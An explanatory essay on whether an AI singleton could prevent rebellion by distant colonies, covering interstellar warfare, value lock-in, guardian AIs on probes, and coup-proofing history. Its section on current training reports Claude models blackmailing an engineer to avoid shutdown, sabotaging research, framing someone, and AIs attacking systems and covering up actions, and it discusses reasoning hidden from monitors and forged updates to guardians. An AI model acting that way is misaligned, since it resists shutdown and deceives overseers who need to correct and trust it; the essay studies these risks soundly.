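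Millidge (2025) examines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Each side has all the technology that known physics allows and can use the energy of its whole galaxy. The attacker has three main weapons.

The first is a laser. If the attacker combined the output of many stars, the beam could deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a target a few hundred kilometres across. Breaking the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in roughly a millisecond. (Millidge says 10 microseconds, which does not follow from these figures, but either is far too short for anyone to react.) There would be no warning, because the beam itself travels at the speed of light. However, the attacker would see the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker would have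 to predict 5 million years of motion. Stars move predictably enough for that, but a habitat that changed course at random every few thousand years could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

Missiles travelling close to the speed of light can correct their course as they approach, so they can hit moving targets. But they are slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has time to prepare. The defender can make a missile miss without destroying it, by pushing it slightly with a laser while it is still far enough away. This takes far less energy than launching the missile did.

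Invasion ships are the least promising weapon. They have to slow down before landing, which means carrying fuel for braking and pointing a bright exhaust at the enemy for perhaps thousands of years. They would then have to fight a civilisation with all its industry nearby.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender could hold out with far fewer resources than the attacker would need. A machine that only wanted to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy and leaving its neighbours alone. An attacker who hated the defender might fight anyway, even if it lost more than it gained.

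The defender has to prepare in advance, though, because a civilisation that had built everything around its stars would be an easy target. To be safe, it would have to take hydrogen out of the stars and distribute it among billions of moving habitats, with spare factories and sensors hidden in the dark. In a talk about the essay, Rob Wiblin points out that humanity is nowhere near this position, since we live on one planet whose orbit is predictable far into the future.

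Scattering would also be an awkward strategy for a singleton. The largest and fastest minds need their parts close together, so a scattered singleton would lose some of its ability to think. It would also need more subagents, and hiding them to protect against outside attack would give rebels inside the singleton more places to hide.

### A war between neighbouring stars

A rebel colony would probably be much closer than Andromeda. The table shows how old the attacker's information would be when a laser beam arrived, and how much warning a defender who saw a missile launch would have. A missile travelling d light years at a fraction v of the speed of light arrives d/v − d years after the light from its launch.

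| Distance | Age of laser targeting data | Warning, missile at 90% of light speed | Warning, missile at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.2 light years) | 8.5 years | Under 6 months | About 16 days |
| Across the galaxy (100,000 light years) | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

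Millidge thinks the defender would have only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, much less than between galaxies. A habitat that changed course every few thousand years would be quite safe from a laser in Andromeda but an easy target for one at the nearest star. To evade the nearer laser, it would have to change course every few years or months, which would take far more fuel.

The analysis also leaves out most of what makes a rebellion different from an invasion. Millidge ignores espionage and cyberattacks, and assumes that each civilisation is fairly unified. Rebels might know where the hidden factories were, and some of them might operate the lasers meant to stop incoming missiles. They also would not have to cross intergalactic space or slow down on arrival. In Millidge's war, the attacker's best hope is to get a few self-replicating machines into the defender's galaxy to build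 weapons at close range, whereas rebels would already have whole star systems there when the war began.

Gwern goes further in *Colder Wars*, arguing that interstellar war would strongly favour the attacker. In the early Cold War, a nuclear first strike was tempting because it could come from many directions at once, would be devastating, could not be stopped and gave little warning. Gwern thinks all of this would be even more true in space. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, contains an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres across, and an attacker could send one towards Earth. Blowing it up at the last minute would not help much, because the fragments would still arrive with nearly the same energy.

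Pushing the object off course much earlier would help. Changing its sideways speed by one metre per second a year before impact would make it miss its original target by about 31,500 kilometres, or five times the Earth's radius. But an object travelling at half the speed of light would still be half a light year away then, and the defenders would have to find it and hit it at that distance. Gwern accepts that telescopes and a massive laser could defeat any plausible fleet. An asteroid is harder to stop because it can carry its own lasers, dug into the rock, which only have to survive until it arrives. Gwern is unsure which side would win.

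The two essays disagree partly because they imagine different defenders. Gwern's defender lives on a planet and cannot move, while Millidge's has left its planets and scattered. A new colony would be more like Gwern's. Its few factories would orbit a star whose position everyone knew, so the capital might be able to destroy it with fairly few resources. After a few thousand years of growth, the colony could be much more like Millidge's.

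Gwern also doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter attacks. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to the country that launched it, and a bomb's residue identifies its maker. An asteroid from the victim's own system would carry no such evidence, and one colony could steal an object from another and throw it at a third. If a singleton with 1,000 colonies lost a planet this way, it might not know which colony was responsible or whether the attack was a rebellion. It could punish all of them, but that would give the loyal ones a reason to revolt.

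### What rebels could do if defence were easy

If defence had a large advantage over attack, a rebel system could keep its independence but could not conquer others. A singleton with ten billion systems would therefore lose almost nothing from each revolt. But revolts would also be more likely to succeed, and colonies that saw one succeed might rebel too.

The singleton might still be able to win by sheer size. Millidge's two galaxies are about equally strong, but a single rebel system would face an opponent with vastly more resources. Suppose the rebels devote a tenth of their output to defence, and an attacker needs 1,000 times the defender's resources to win. The singleton would then need the output of 100 systems. That is a lot to use against one system, but it is a tiny fraction of the output of ten billion, and it might be worthwhile if it discouraged other colonies from rebelling.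 However, it would be hard to find 100 loyal systems close enough to help, and a long siege would give the rebels time to scatter.

This advantage would shrink if the rebels could grow. They could not take occupied systems, but they could claim empty ones. *A nightwatchman on every probe* lists unrestrained expansion as one of three serious harms that a single rogue system could do even if defence were easy. A revolt would stay about the same size if the galaxy were already full, but rebels who started early might end up with much of it, especially if they were willing to expand faster than the singleton was.

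The other two harms are disasters that spread, such as vacuum decay, and enormous suffering inside the rebel system itself. Strong defences would not stop an expanding bubble of vacuum. They would make the suffering harder to end, because weapons that could repel conquerors would also block rescuers.

### What rebels could do if attack were easy

If attack had the advantage over defense, one rebel system might be able to destroy the capital and many loyal colonies before anyone could respond. The singleton could also destroy the rebels, but only if it learned of the revolt in time and knew whom to attack. That threat would give colonies more reason to obey.

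Both sides would then have a reason to strike first. A colony that only wanted to govern itself might attack the capital before declaring independence, because it would know that the capital might destroy it as a precaution. The capital, knowing this, might attack a colony that was only building a large telescope. Neither could easily reassure the other, because a reply to any question would take several years to arrive.

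## Could a singleton make rebellion all but impossible?

If none of a singleton's subagents ever wanted to rebel, it would not have to find distant rebels or defeat them in a war. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could keep subagents loyal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that an institution could achieve this if it invested enough, and they leave open whether any will. Some steps in their argument are much better supported than others.

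### Storing a goal exactly

Founders have always struggled to leave a full record of what they wanted. The Bible, for example, contains too little of its writers' thinking to show what they would have said about a new technology. With AI, founders could store a mind instead of a text, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. That mind's goal could be as simple as a ban on certain weapons or as complicated as always doing what some group of people would have wanted.

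A stored mind is a long string of digits, and computers can copy digits exactly. Suppose an archive keeps several copies of each binary digit, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage before the next inspection. Inspectors then restore each digit to the value most copies hold. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%. With five, it is about 0.001%, and with eleven, less than one in a billion. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with far less storage.

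An AI also has to keep small hardware errors from building up as it thinks. The simplest method is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. To keep the overall error rate constant, the number of machines per step only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation with a trillion steps therefore needs twice as many machines per step as one with a million.

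These methods depend on errors being independent. A meteorite that hits a computer damages every digit at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about one in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to be much tougher, because it could not catch a disease and could use nuclear power to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

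### Judging new situations

An exact record of a goal is not much use if nobody can tell what the goal requires. For example, a constitution might give every person one vote, but if people later learned to copy their minds in minutes, it might not be clear whether each copy should get a vote.

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines a hegemon that wants to preserve a complicated constitution forever. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives that AI authority over the army and police, and stores copies of it in several places. The AIs that do the daily work will learn and change, so the hegemon periodically reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the US Constitution.

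A reloaded original has had no chance to drift, but it knows nothing about what has happened since its creation. Someone has to brief it, and its verdict might depend on the briefing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest reloading several copies, informing them in different ways and letting them compare their conclusions. If they still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best.

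This gets harder as the world changes, because an older judge has more to learn before it can decide anything. Suppose an AI built to protect democracy studies a thousand years of later history and concludes that elections are no longer necessary. Some of its founders might accept this as a sensible response to new evidence, while others would call it a betrayal. Error correction cannot settle which of them is right, since the AI may have processed every digit correctly. The concepts the founders used to state the goal could also change in meaning as the AI learned more.

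The institution could avoid such questions by refusing to investigate them. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values could last if the institution prevented the philosophical progress that would expose the incoherence. An institution even more averse to change could also halt technology to avoid dilemmas its founders had not considered. This option makes them especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. It would work less well over billions of years, because a civilisation that stopped inventing too early could not leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

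They also consider whether institutions that keep doing philosophy might all end up with much the same values, perhaps because there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually find. If so, founders with different values could preserve those values only by stopping their institutions from doing philosophy.

### Holding on to power

A faithful AI also has to stay in charge. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber all other agents and give them every essential job, so no strike or mutiny could bring it down. Its subjects might still change its policies by voting, if its goals allowed that. It would mainly have to stop anyone from building weapons that could threaten it and from settling territory outside its control.

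Cybersecurity is their main uncertainty here. A single attack might disable a highly centralised world but do less harm to one with many independent systems. The institution might also have to forbid any AI more capable than its own, because its loyal AIs might not understand what a much more capable system was doing.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, also thinks that advanced technology could remove most of the causes that ended earlier regimes, though he admits that the case for lock-in is under-developed. Competition between societies seems less likely to disappear, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked by its neighbours. For a singleton, the remaining danger is that it would create its own competitors by founding colonies that drifted away.

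Karnofsky adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society has to keep choosing to leave its future open, whereas a few years under rulers who want permanence might be enough to close it for good.

The rulers would not need all of the technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they have a 12% chance of lasting twenty periods, or about ten million years. If that risk halves from one period to the next, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Most of the danger then comes in the first few decades, when the rulers still rely on ordinary methods.

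MacAskill thinks the subjects of such a regime might sincerely support it. Most new minds would probably be AIs, and whoever designed them could choose their preferences. A dictator who was certain that the population would never rebel would not need to watch it. MacAskill also imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, although the copies might become rivals. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AIs to give founders more control than copies of human minds would.

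Some threats would remain even if every subagent were loyal. The singleton might meet aliens who are already stronger than it is, although judging by the models that Finnveden and colleagues trust most, such a meeting is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will eventually run out, and unknown physics may pose other dangers. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach, so an institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

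### Can anyone give an AI the right goals?

All of this assumes that people can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the others. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

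They also argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. Human-level AI would be enough, so the institution would not have to control anything much more intelligent than its founders. It could use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any competitor that used faster, cheaper ones. It could also accept an AI that only roughly shared its values, since its founders might well prefer a single imperfect handover to thousands of generations of descendants who each changed things a little.

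Only an institution that is already dominant has the second of these advantages. A project still racing for dominance doesn't have time for slow methods, and it may need AI to win the race. It might therefore have to trust its AI with an army before learning how to align it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this could end in catastrophe, but they think misaligned AI would then probably rule the world, so ordinary human politics would not return. Such an AI would have the same difficulty keeping its own subagents loyal.

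### Colonists built to obey

In a footnote to his paper on evolution, Bostrom considers how a singleton could enforce its laws across space. It could give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require colonists to build the same desire into any descendants or probes they made. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

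Rebellion is much less likely in the long run if the chance of disloyalty falls with each generation. Suppose each probe builds and launches the next. If every probe has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that the line stays loyal for 1,000 generations is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the chance of disloyalty starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the line has about a 98% chance of staying loyal forever.

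A real wave of colonisation would launch more and more probes. If generation k has N_k probes, and each independently has a small chance p_k of defecting, the expected number of defections over all time is

E = N₀p₀ + N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …

and the chance that nobody ever defects is about e^(−E). To keep that chance high, the singleton has to keep the whole sum small. The table shows what happens when the first probe has a 1% chance of defecting.

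| Probes in each generation | Chance that each one defects | Expected defections | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1, for 1,000 generations | Always 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| Always 1, forever | Halves each time | 0.02 | 98% |
| Doubles, for 1,000 generations | Halves each time | 10 | 0.005% |
| Doubles, forever | Falls to a quarter each time | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, forever | Halves each time | 0.12 | 89% |

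When the number of probes doubles each generation, the chance of defection has to fall by more than half, because halving it still adds 0.01 expected defections per generation. But nothing in space can double 1,000 times. Reaching ten billion star systems takes only about 33 doublings, which would bring the expected number of defections to 0.34 and the chance of none to about 71%. Bostrom points out elsewhere in the paper that even expansion at the speed of light increases resources only with the square of time. The last row of the table uses that kind of growth, and halving works fairly well there.

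These figures count only defections that occur when a colonist is made. A colony that starts out loyal can still turn disloyal later, and better checks on new colonists wouldn't prevent that. If each of ten billion colonies had a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning disloyal in any given year, there would be one revolt per century on average, or about 10,000 over a million years. The singleton would have to keep improving its existing colonies too, and they would have to be loyal enough to accept the improvements.

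Learning makes rebellion difficult to rule out. Bostrom warns that perhaps only a static society could prevent learning's unpredictable effects. This also applies to colonists, who cannot remain static if they have to survive around an unfamiliar star. He nevertheless considers enforcement "at root a technical problem" and notes that a singleton could delay large-scale colonisation until it had solved that problem.

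Loyal colonists could also come into conflict if they interpreted the law differently. Two colonies 1,000 light years apart might each believe the other had broken it, and neither could get a ruling from the capital in time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that every colony could carry an agreed procedure for settling such differences. This should work well for disputes the founders could foresee, but the colonies might also disagree about what the procedure meant.

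### A guardian on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, proposes a way to let colonists change as much as they like. Each probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent guardian, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founded. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

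The guardian would watch the growth of local industry and the creation of any new superintelligence, so that nothing could interfere with its work. It would stop anyone from seizing other people's resources, trying to destroy the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. No probe could leave for another star without a copy of the guardian. It would also enforce any limits on racing for resources. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves however they wished.

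Guardians could also make long-distance agreements possible. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend some of his resources on creating as much happiness as possible, and in return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Earl cannot easily check on Andy, and if Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before he finds out. A guardian in Andromeda could monitor Andy and enforce the contract without that delay. Guardians might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

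Bostrom's proposal requires every colonist to stay loyal. Here only the guardians have to, and their job is much narrower. A guardian does not need an opinion on how to raise children or run an economy, so it should have fewer reasons to change. But it cannot stop learning altogether, because it has to recognise dangerous technologies that its designers never saw. It also has to decide what counts as suffering in minds unlike any that exist today.

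Legitimate authorities could update the guardians' rules. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, every guardian would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all the guardians would learn to look for it. The essay leaves open how people would decide on prohibitions. A warning would also take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and someone on the far side might make the same discovery before it arrived. The essay suggests that it might be better to delay expansion until humanity has invented nearly everything it can, because it would then know more about what the guardians had to prevent.

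The nightwatchman essay discusses several objections, including that the founders might lock in bad rules. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, but if they are too narrow or too easy to change, somebody will find a loophole or rewrite them. A forged update might be the most dangerous kind of rebellion, because it could turn the guardians against the people they protect without a battle.

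Another objection is that all the guardians might share a flaw. If every system has the same design, a hidden bug in it would endanger the whole civilisation at once. Using different designs would reduce this risk but raise the chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 5% chance that every system fails. With 20 designs spread over different systems, it is practically impossible for all of them to be flawed, but there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Variety would therefore make things much worse if a single rogue system could destroy everything. If rogue systems could only harm themselves, the expected loss would be 5% of systems either way, and variety would prevent a total loss.

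Putting the same pair of different designs in every system might be better than either option. If each design could stop the other from doing harm, the protection would fail only if both were flawed, which has a probability of 0.25%. This assumes that the flaws are independent and that neither guardian could overpower the other. Designs from the same laboratory, or from the same earlier AI, might well share flaws.

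Guardians would also take away some privacy and freedom, since each might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its system. The essay suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But nobody would then be left to stop a cruel society from creating enormous suffering.

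The proposal's supporters do not think any present government should have this power. They expect that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems that can enforce only a precise list of rules. If such guarantees are impossible, they would probably oppose their own plan. This condition is very hard to meet, because a proof about a program is only as good as its definitions. A guardian could be proven to always follow a rule against "astronomical suffering" even if the rule covered the wrong cases.

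### How well does training instil values today?

Current AI systems provide some evidence about the assumption that all of these proposals depend on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a failure in its Claude models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers think the main cause was that the safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When a model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

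Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%. Training on conversations in which an AI gave careful advice to a human facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in these conversations faced no dilemma of its own. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

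The results suggest that training can instil something broader than a list of forbidden acts. They also show that a good test score can be misleading, because training directly on situations like those in the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A governor on a distant colony would face such situations for most of its existence.

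Identical alignment training does not guarantee identical values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them all the same alignment training, and found that the models could still end up with different values. Two guardians could therefore go through the same final training and still disagree about a case that it did not cover.

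Progress may be quick where researchers can measure the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the failures and worked on a test that the AI researchers had not used. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A singleton with centuries and millions of such AI researchers might get much further, but it would still face the risk of failures that nobody had thought to measure.

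People who work on the problem remain cautious. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

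Lindsey adds that such behaviour may become harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Finnveden and colleagues count on future AIs being much easier to read than human minds, which is one of their main reasons for thinking AIs could be more reliable than human officials.

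Reliable alignment may still be possible despite today's failures, since the methods are only a few years old. But a singleton would need far more reliability than any current test can demonstrate. If an AI behaves perfectly in 1,000 independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. Establishing a failure rate below one in a trillion with the same confidence would take about three trillion perfect trials. A singleton could copy its AI and run that many trials, but they could not include situations that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

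## What does the record of human rulers show about guarding against revolt?

Nobody can yet prove that an AI will stay loyal, so a singleton might have to guard against its own subagents, much as rulers guard against their own generals. A coup is a seizure of power by a small group inside the state, usually soldiers. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) reports that plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and that about half succeeded. Rulers learned to prevent coups, and political scientists have since tried to measure what rulers lost by doing so.

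### How rulers protect themselves from their armies

Quinlivan uses the term "coup-proofing" for everything a regime does to stop its own soldiers from seizing power. He found the same five methods in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that spied on the soldiers and each other. They gave regular officers a good technical education, and spent enough money to keep all these groups content. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, adds that many rulers purge rival officers, often move commanders around, and stop different branches from training together.

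Quinlivan argues that educating officers makes their plots easier to discover, because skilled officers understand how hard it would be to defeat the ruler's guards and so want more units on their side and a more detailed plan. If each conspirator has an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 10 members has a 40% chance of discovery, and one with 50 members has a 92% chance.

A ruler usually cannot find enough trusted people to do everything. Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority that made up about 12% of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order during a serious internal conflict can require 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. A large army for foreign wars would require many more, so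 the regime had to arm people it trusted less.

The guards themselves can also threaten the ruler. In 1973 Nazim Kzar, who alone ran security for Iraq's ruling party, nearly carried out a coup, and the regime then divided the work among more agencies. When Syria's president Asad fell ill in 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in the capital. Asad brought in other elite units, which confronted Rifaat's troops for about a month before Rifaat backed down. If there had been only one guard force, it might have decided the succession.

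Coup-proofing seems to have worked well for these rulers. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, the year Asad took power. Asad was still president when the article appeared in 1999. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and faced uprisings in the north and south, but he kept control of Baghdad throughout.

### The price on the battlefield

Shortly before their 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the attack. Syria gave its own to the president's guards and to two divisions in the rear, so the troops who launched its surprise attack had to use older ones. Syria's new tanks went into battle later, in desperate attempts to break through. Quinlivan considers this a drawback of coup-proofing, although Syria also wanted a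 strong reserve to exploit any breakthrough.

Rival armies under one ruler can find it hard to work together even when each fights well. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard, the regime's second army, had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, tested whether coup-proofing generally makes armies less effective. They found that in battles, the more an attacker had coup-proofed its army relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each enemy soldier killed. They argue that coup-proofing reduces soldiers' initiative, worsens leadership, and makes it harder for units to coordinate.

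The result fits the Syrian and Iraqi cases, but statistics of this kind have weaknesses. As Sudduth explains, researchers usually measure coup-proofing by how a country divides its forces among rival organisations. This measure misses purges and political promotions, and the figures on the size of each force are not always consistent. Governments that fear coups may also have bad armies for other reasons, such as corruption.

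In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge compares North and South Vietnam from 1963 to 1975, and Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988. The two Vietnams had much in common culturally and the South had plenty of American equipment, yet the North generally fought better. Talmadge attributes such differences to how regimes promote officers, train troops, organise command and share information. A regime that fears a coup tends to promote officers for loyalty, restrict training and keep commanders from talking to each other. One that fears a foreign enemy more tends to do the opposite, even if it is just as authoritarian.

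For most of its war with Iran, Iraq's army fought poorly. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses declassified documents to show that this changed when Saddam came to see the threats differently. According to Sudduth's summary, Saddam realised that if he lost the war, either Iran or his own frustrated officers could remove him. He began to promote officers on merit and let commanders train together, and the army improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988.

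This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the ruler, the army and the enemy stayed the same. Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq was making heavy use of chemical weapons, so the comparison is still imperfect. But it suggests that a ruler can recover much of the lost strength by relaxing controls, and will do so if a foreign enemy becomes frightening enough. A singleton that knew of no outsiders would lack that reason to relax its controls, and might discover how much they had weakened it only when outsiders arrived.

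*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders also compensate for weakened armies by seeking allies and trying to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sudduth reports that global data from 1970 to 2001 support this argument. A singleton would have no equal to ally with, but it could rely on a few extremely destructive weapons instead of a large and capable fleet. It would then have to worry about who controlled those weapons.

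### Do rival forces stop coups?

Counterbalancing means creating armed forces outside the army's chain of command, such as presidential guards or militarised police. Quinlivan's three regimes all used it and survived, but that does not by itself show that it works. Suppose 60 of 100 rulers counterbalance, 40 do not, and half of each group falls. Then 30 of the 50 survivors would have counterbalanced, and a researcher who studied only survivors might credit the method even though it had made no difference.

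De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies had this problem. Her own work includes both rulers who fell and rulers who survived. She used more than 2,200 sources, including documents, memoirs and news reports, to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.

De Bruin also studied sixteen coup attempts closely to find out why twelve of them failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, counterweights mattered mainly because their members had reasons to fight back. A new regime might disband them, or the old ruler might use them to return to power, so they could not easily trust the plotters. Counterweights also made plots harder to coordinate, but this mattered much less.

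However, counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts. The risk of an attempt was higher in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight, perhaps because regular officers resented losing money and status to it. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin could not rule out the alternative explanation that rulers create counterweights when they already expect a coup. The risk rose after rulers created popular militias or new intelligence services, but not detectably after they created presidential guards or militarised police. Individual cases can differ from the average, as in Ghana, where the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he had built up a presidential guard.

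Counterbalancing could help a ruler and hurt the population. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. Counterbalancing raises the chance of an attempt to 6% but reduces the success rate to a quarter. The ruler's annual risk of being overthrown falls from 2% to 1.5%, while the risk of a failed coup rises from 2% to 4.5%. Failed coups can lead to repression, as in Turkey after 2016, and some turn into wars.

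De Bruin finds that few coup attempts lead to civil war, but that they are more likely to do so when there is an armed counterweight. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a coup in 1965 that became a civil war. If counterweights work because their members are willing to fight, the risk of civil war is hard to avoid.

Other researchers disagree about how much protection rulers gain. According to Sudduth's review, Jonathan Powell's 2012 analysis links large paramilitary forces to fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, but finds no effect from the number of rival military organisations. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, is not convinced that counterbalancing prevents coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and concludes that coup-proofing can end a run of coups and give a ruler more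 time, but that the risk of a coup remains high. Even if that risk were only 3% a year, a ruler would have a 46% chance of losing power to a coup within 20 years, and a singleton would want to last much longer than that.

### Trading a coup for a civil war

A ruler who weakens the army to prevent a coup may also make it easier for rebels outside the government to win. According to Sudduth, Powell studied 49 African states between 1970 and 2000 and found that those with more rival military organisations were more likely to have a civil war. During such a war, the ruler may keep the best troops near the palace instead of sending them to fight. *Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) finds that in authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011, heavy coup-proofing raised the risk of civil war only when the risk of a coup was high. A ruler who felt secure could send the guards to fight in the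 provinces.

Excluding people from government has a similar effect. Philip Roessler found that African rulers who removed rivals and the rivals' ethnic groups from power reduced the risk of a coup but increased the risk of a rebellion. Sudduth explains that the people they removed knew how the government worked and could organise a revolt, and that the government lost local allies who might have warned it. A singleton that replaced every doubtful governor might lose its best sources of information about distant colonies.

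The evidence is mixed. Braithwaite and Sudduth found that authoritarian rulers who purged senior officers after a civil war were less likely to face another. They suggest that a purge shows potential rebels how strong the ruler is. That would work only for a ruler strong enough to carry out the purge safely.

Soldiers can also abandon a ruler without joining the rebels. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali favoured the police and kept his army small and poorly funded. When huge protests began in 2011, the army's officers had little to lose if he fell and did not save him.

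### Why insecure rulers choose weak ministers

The same fear affects whom a ruler appoints. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who needs a minister, or vizier, but worries that an enemy will persuade the minister to switch sides. A competent minister is better at judging which plots would succeed, which is useful to the dictator but also helps the minister see when betrayal is safe.

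A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the enemy is strong 30% of the time and weak otherwise, and can overthrow the dictator only if it is strong and has the minister's help. The minister gains 10 from joining a plot that succeeds, loses 10 from joining one that fails, and gains 1 from staying loyal.

Suppose the enemy is strong 30% of the time, and a minister who betrays the dictator gains 10 if the enemy is strong and loses 10 if it is weak. An incompetent minister cannot tell which is the case. His expected payoff from betrayal is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10, or −4, so he stays loyal. A competent minister can tell, and switches sides whenever the enemy is strong, so a dictator who employs one loses power 30% of the time.

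Suppose that staying in power is worth 100 to the dictator with an incompetent minister and 100 + B with a competent one. If losing power is worth nothing, the dictator should choose the competent minister only if 0.7 × (100 + B) is more than 100, so B must be at least 43. If the enemy were strong only 5% of the time, B would have to be just over 5. Dictators can therefore risk appointing talented ministers when they are secure, but have to settle for mediocre ones when they aren't.

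Threats of punishment do not solve the problem, because a minister who knows that the plot will succeed has no reason to fear them. Appointing an incompetent minister would also fail if the enemy were strong more than 55% of the time, because even he would then gamble on the plot.

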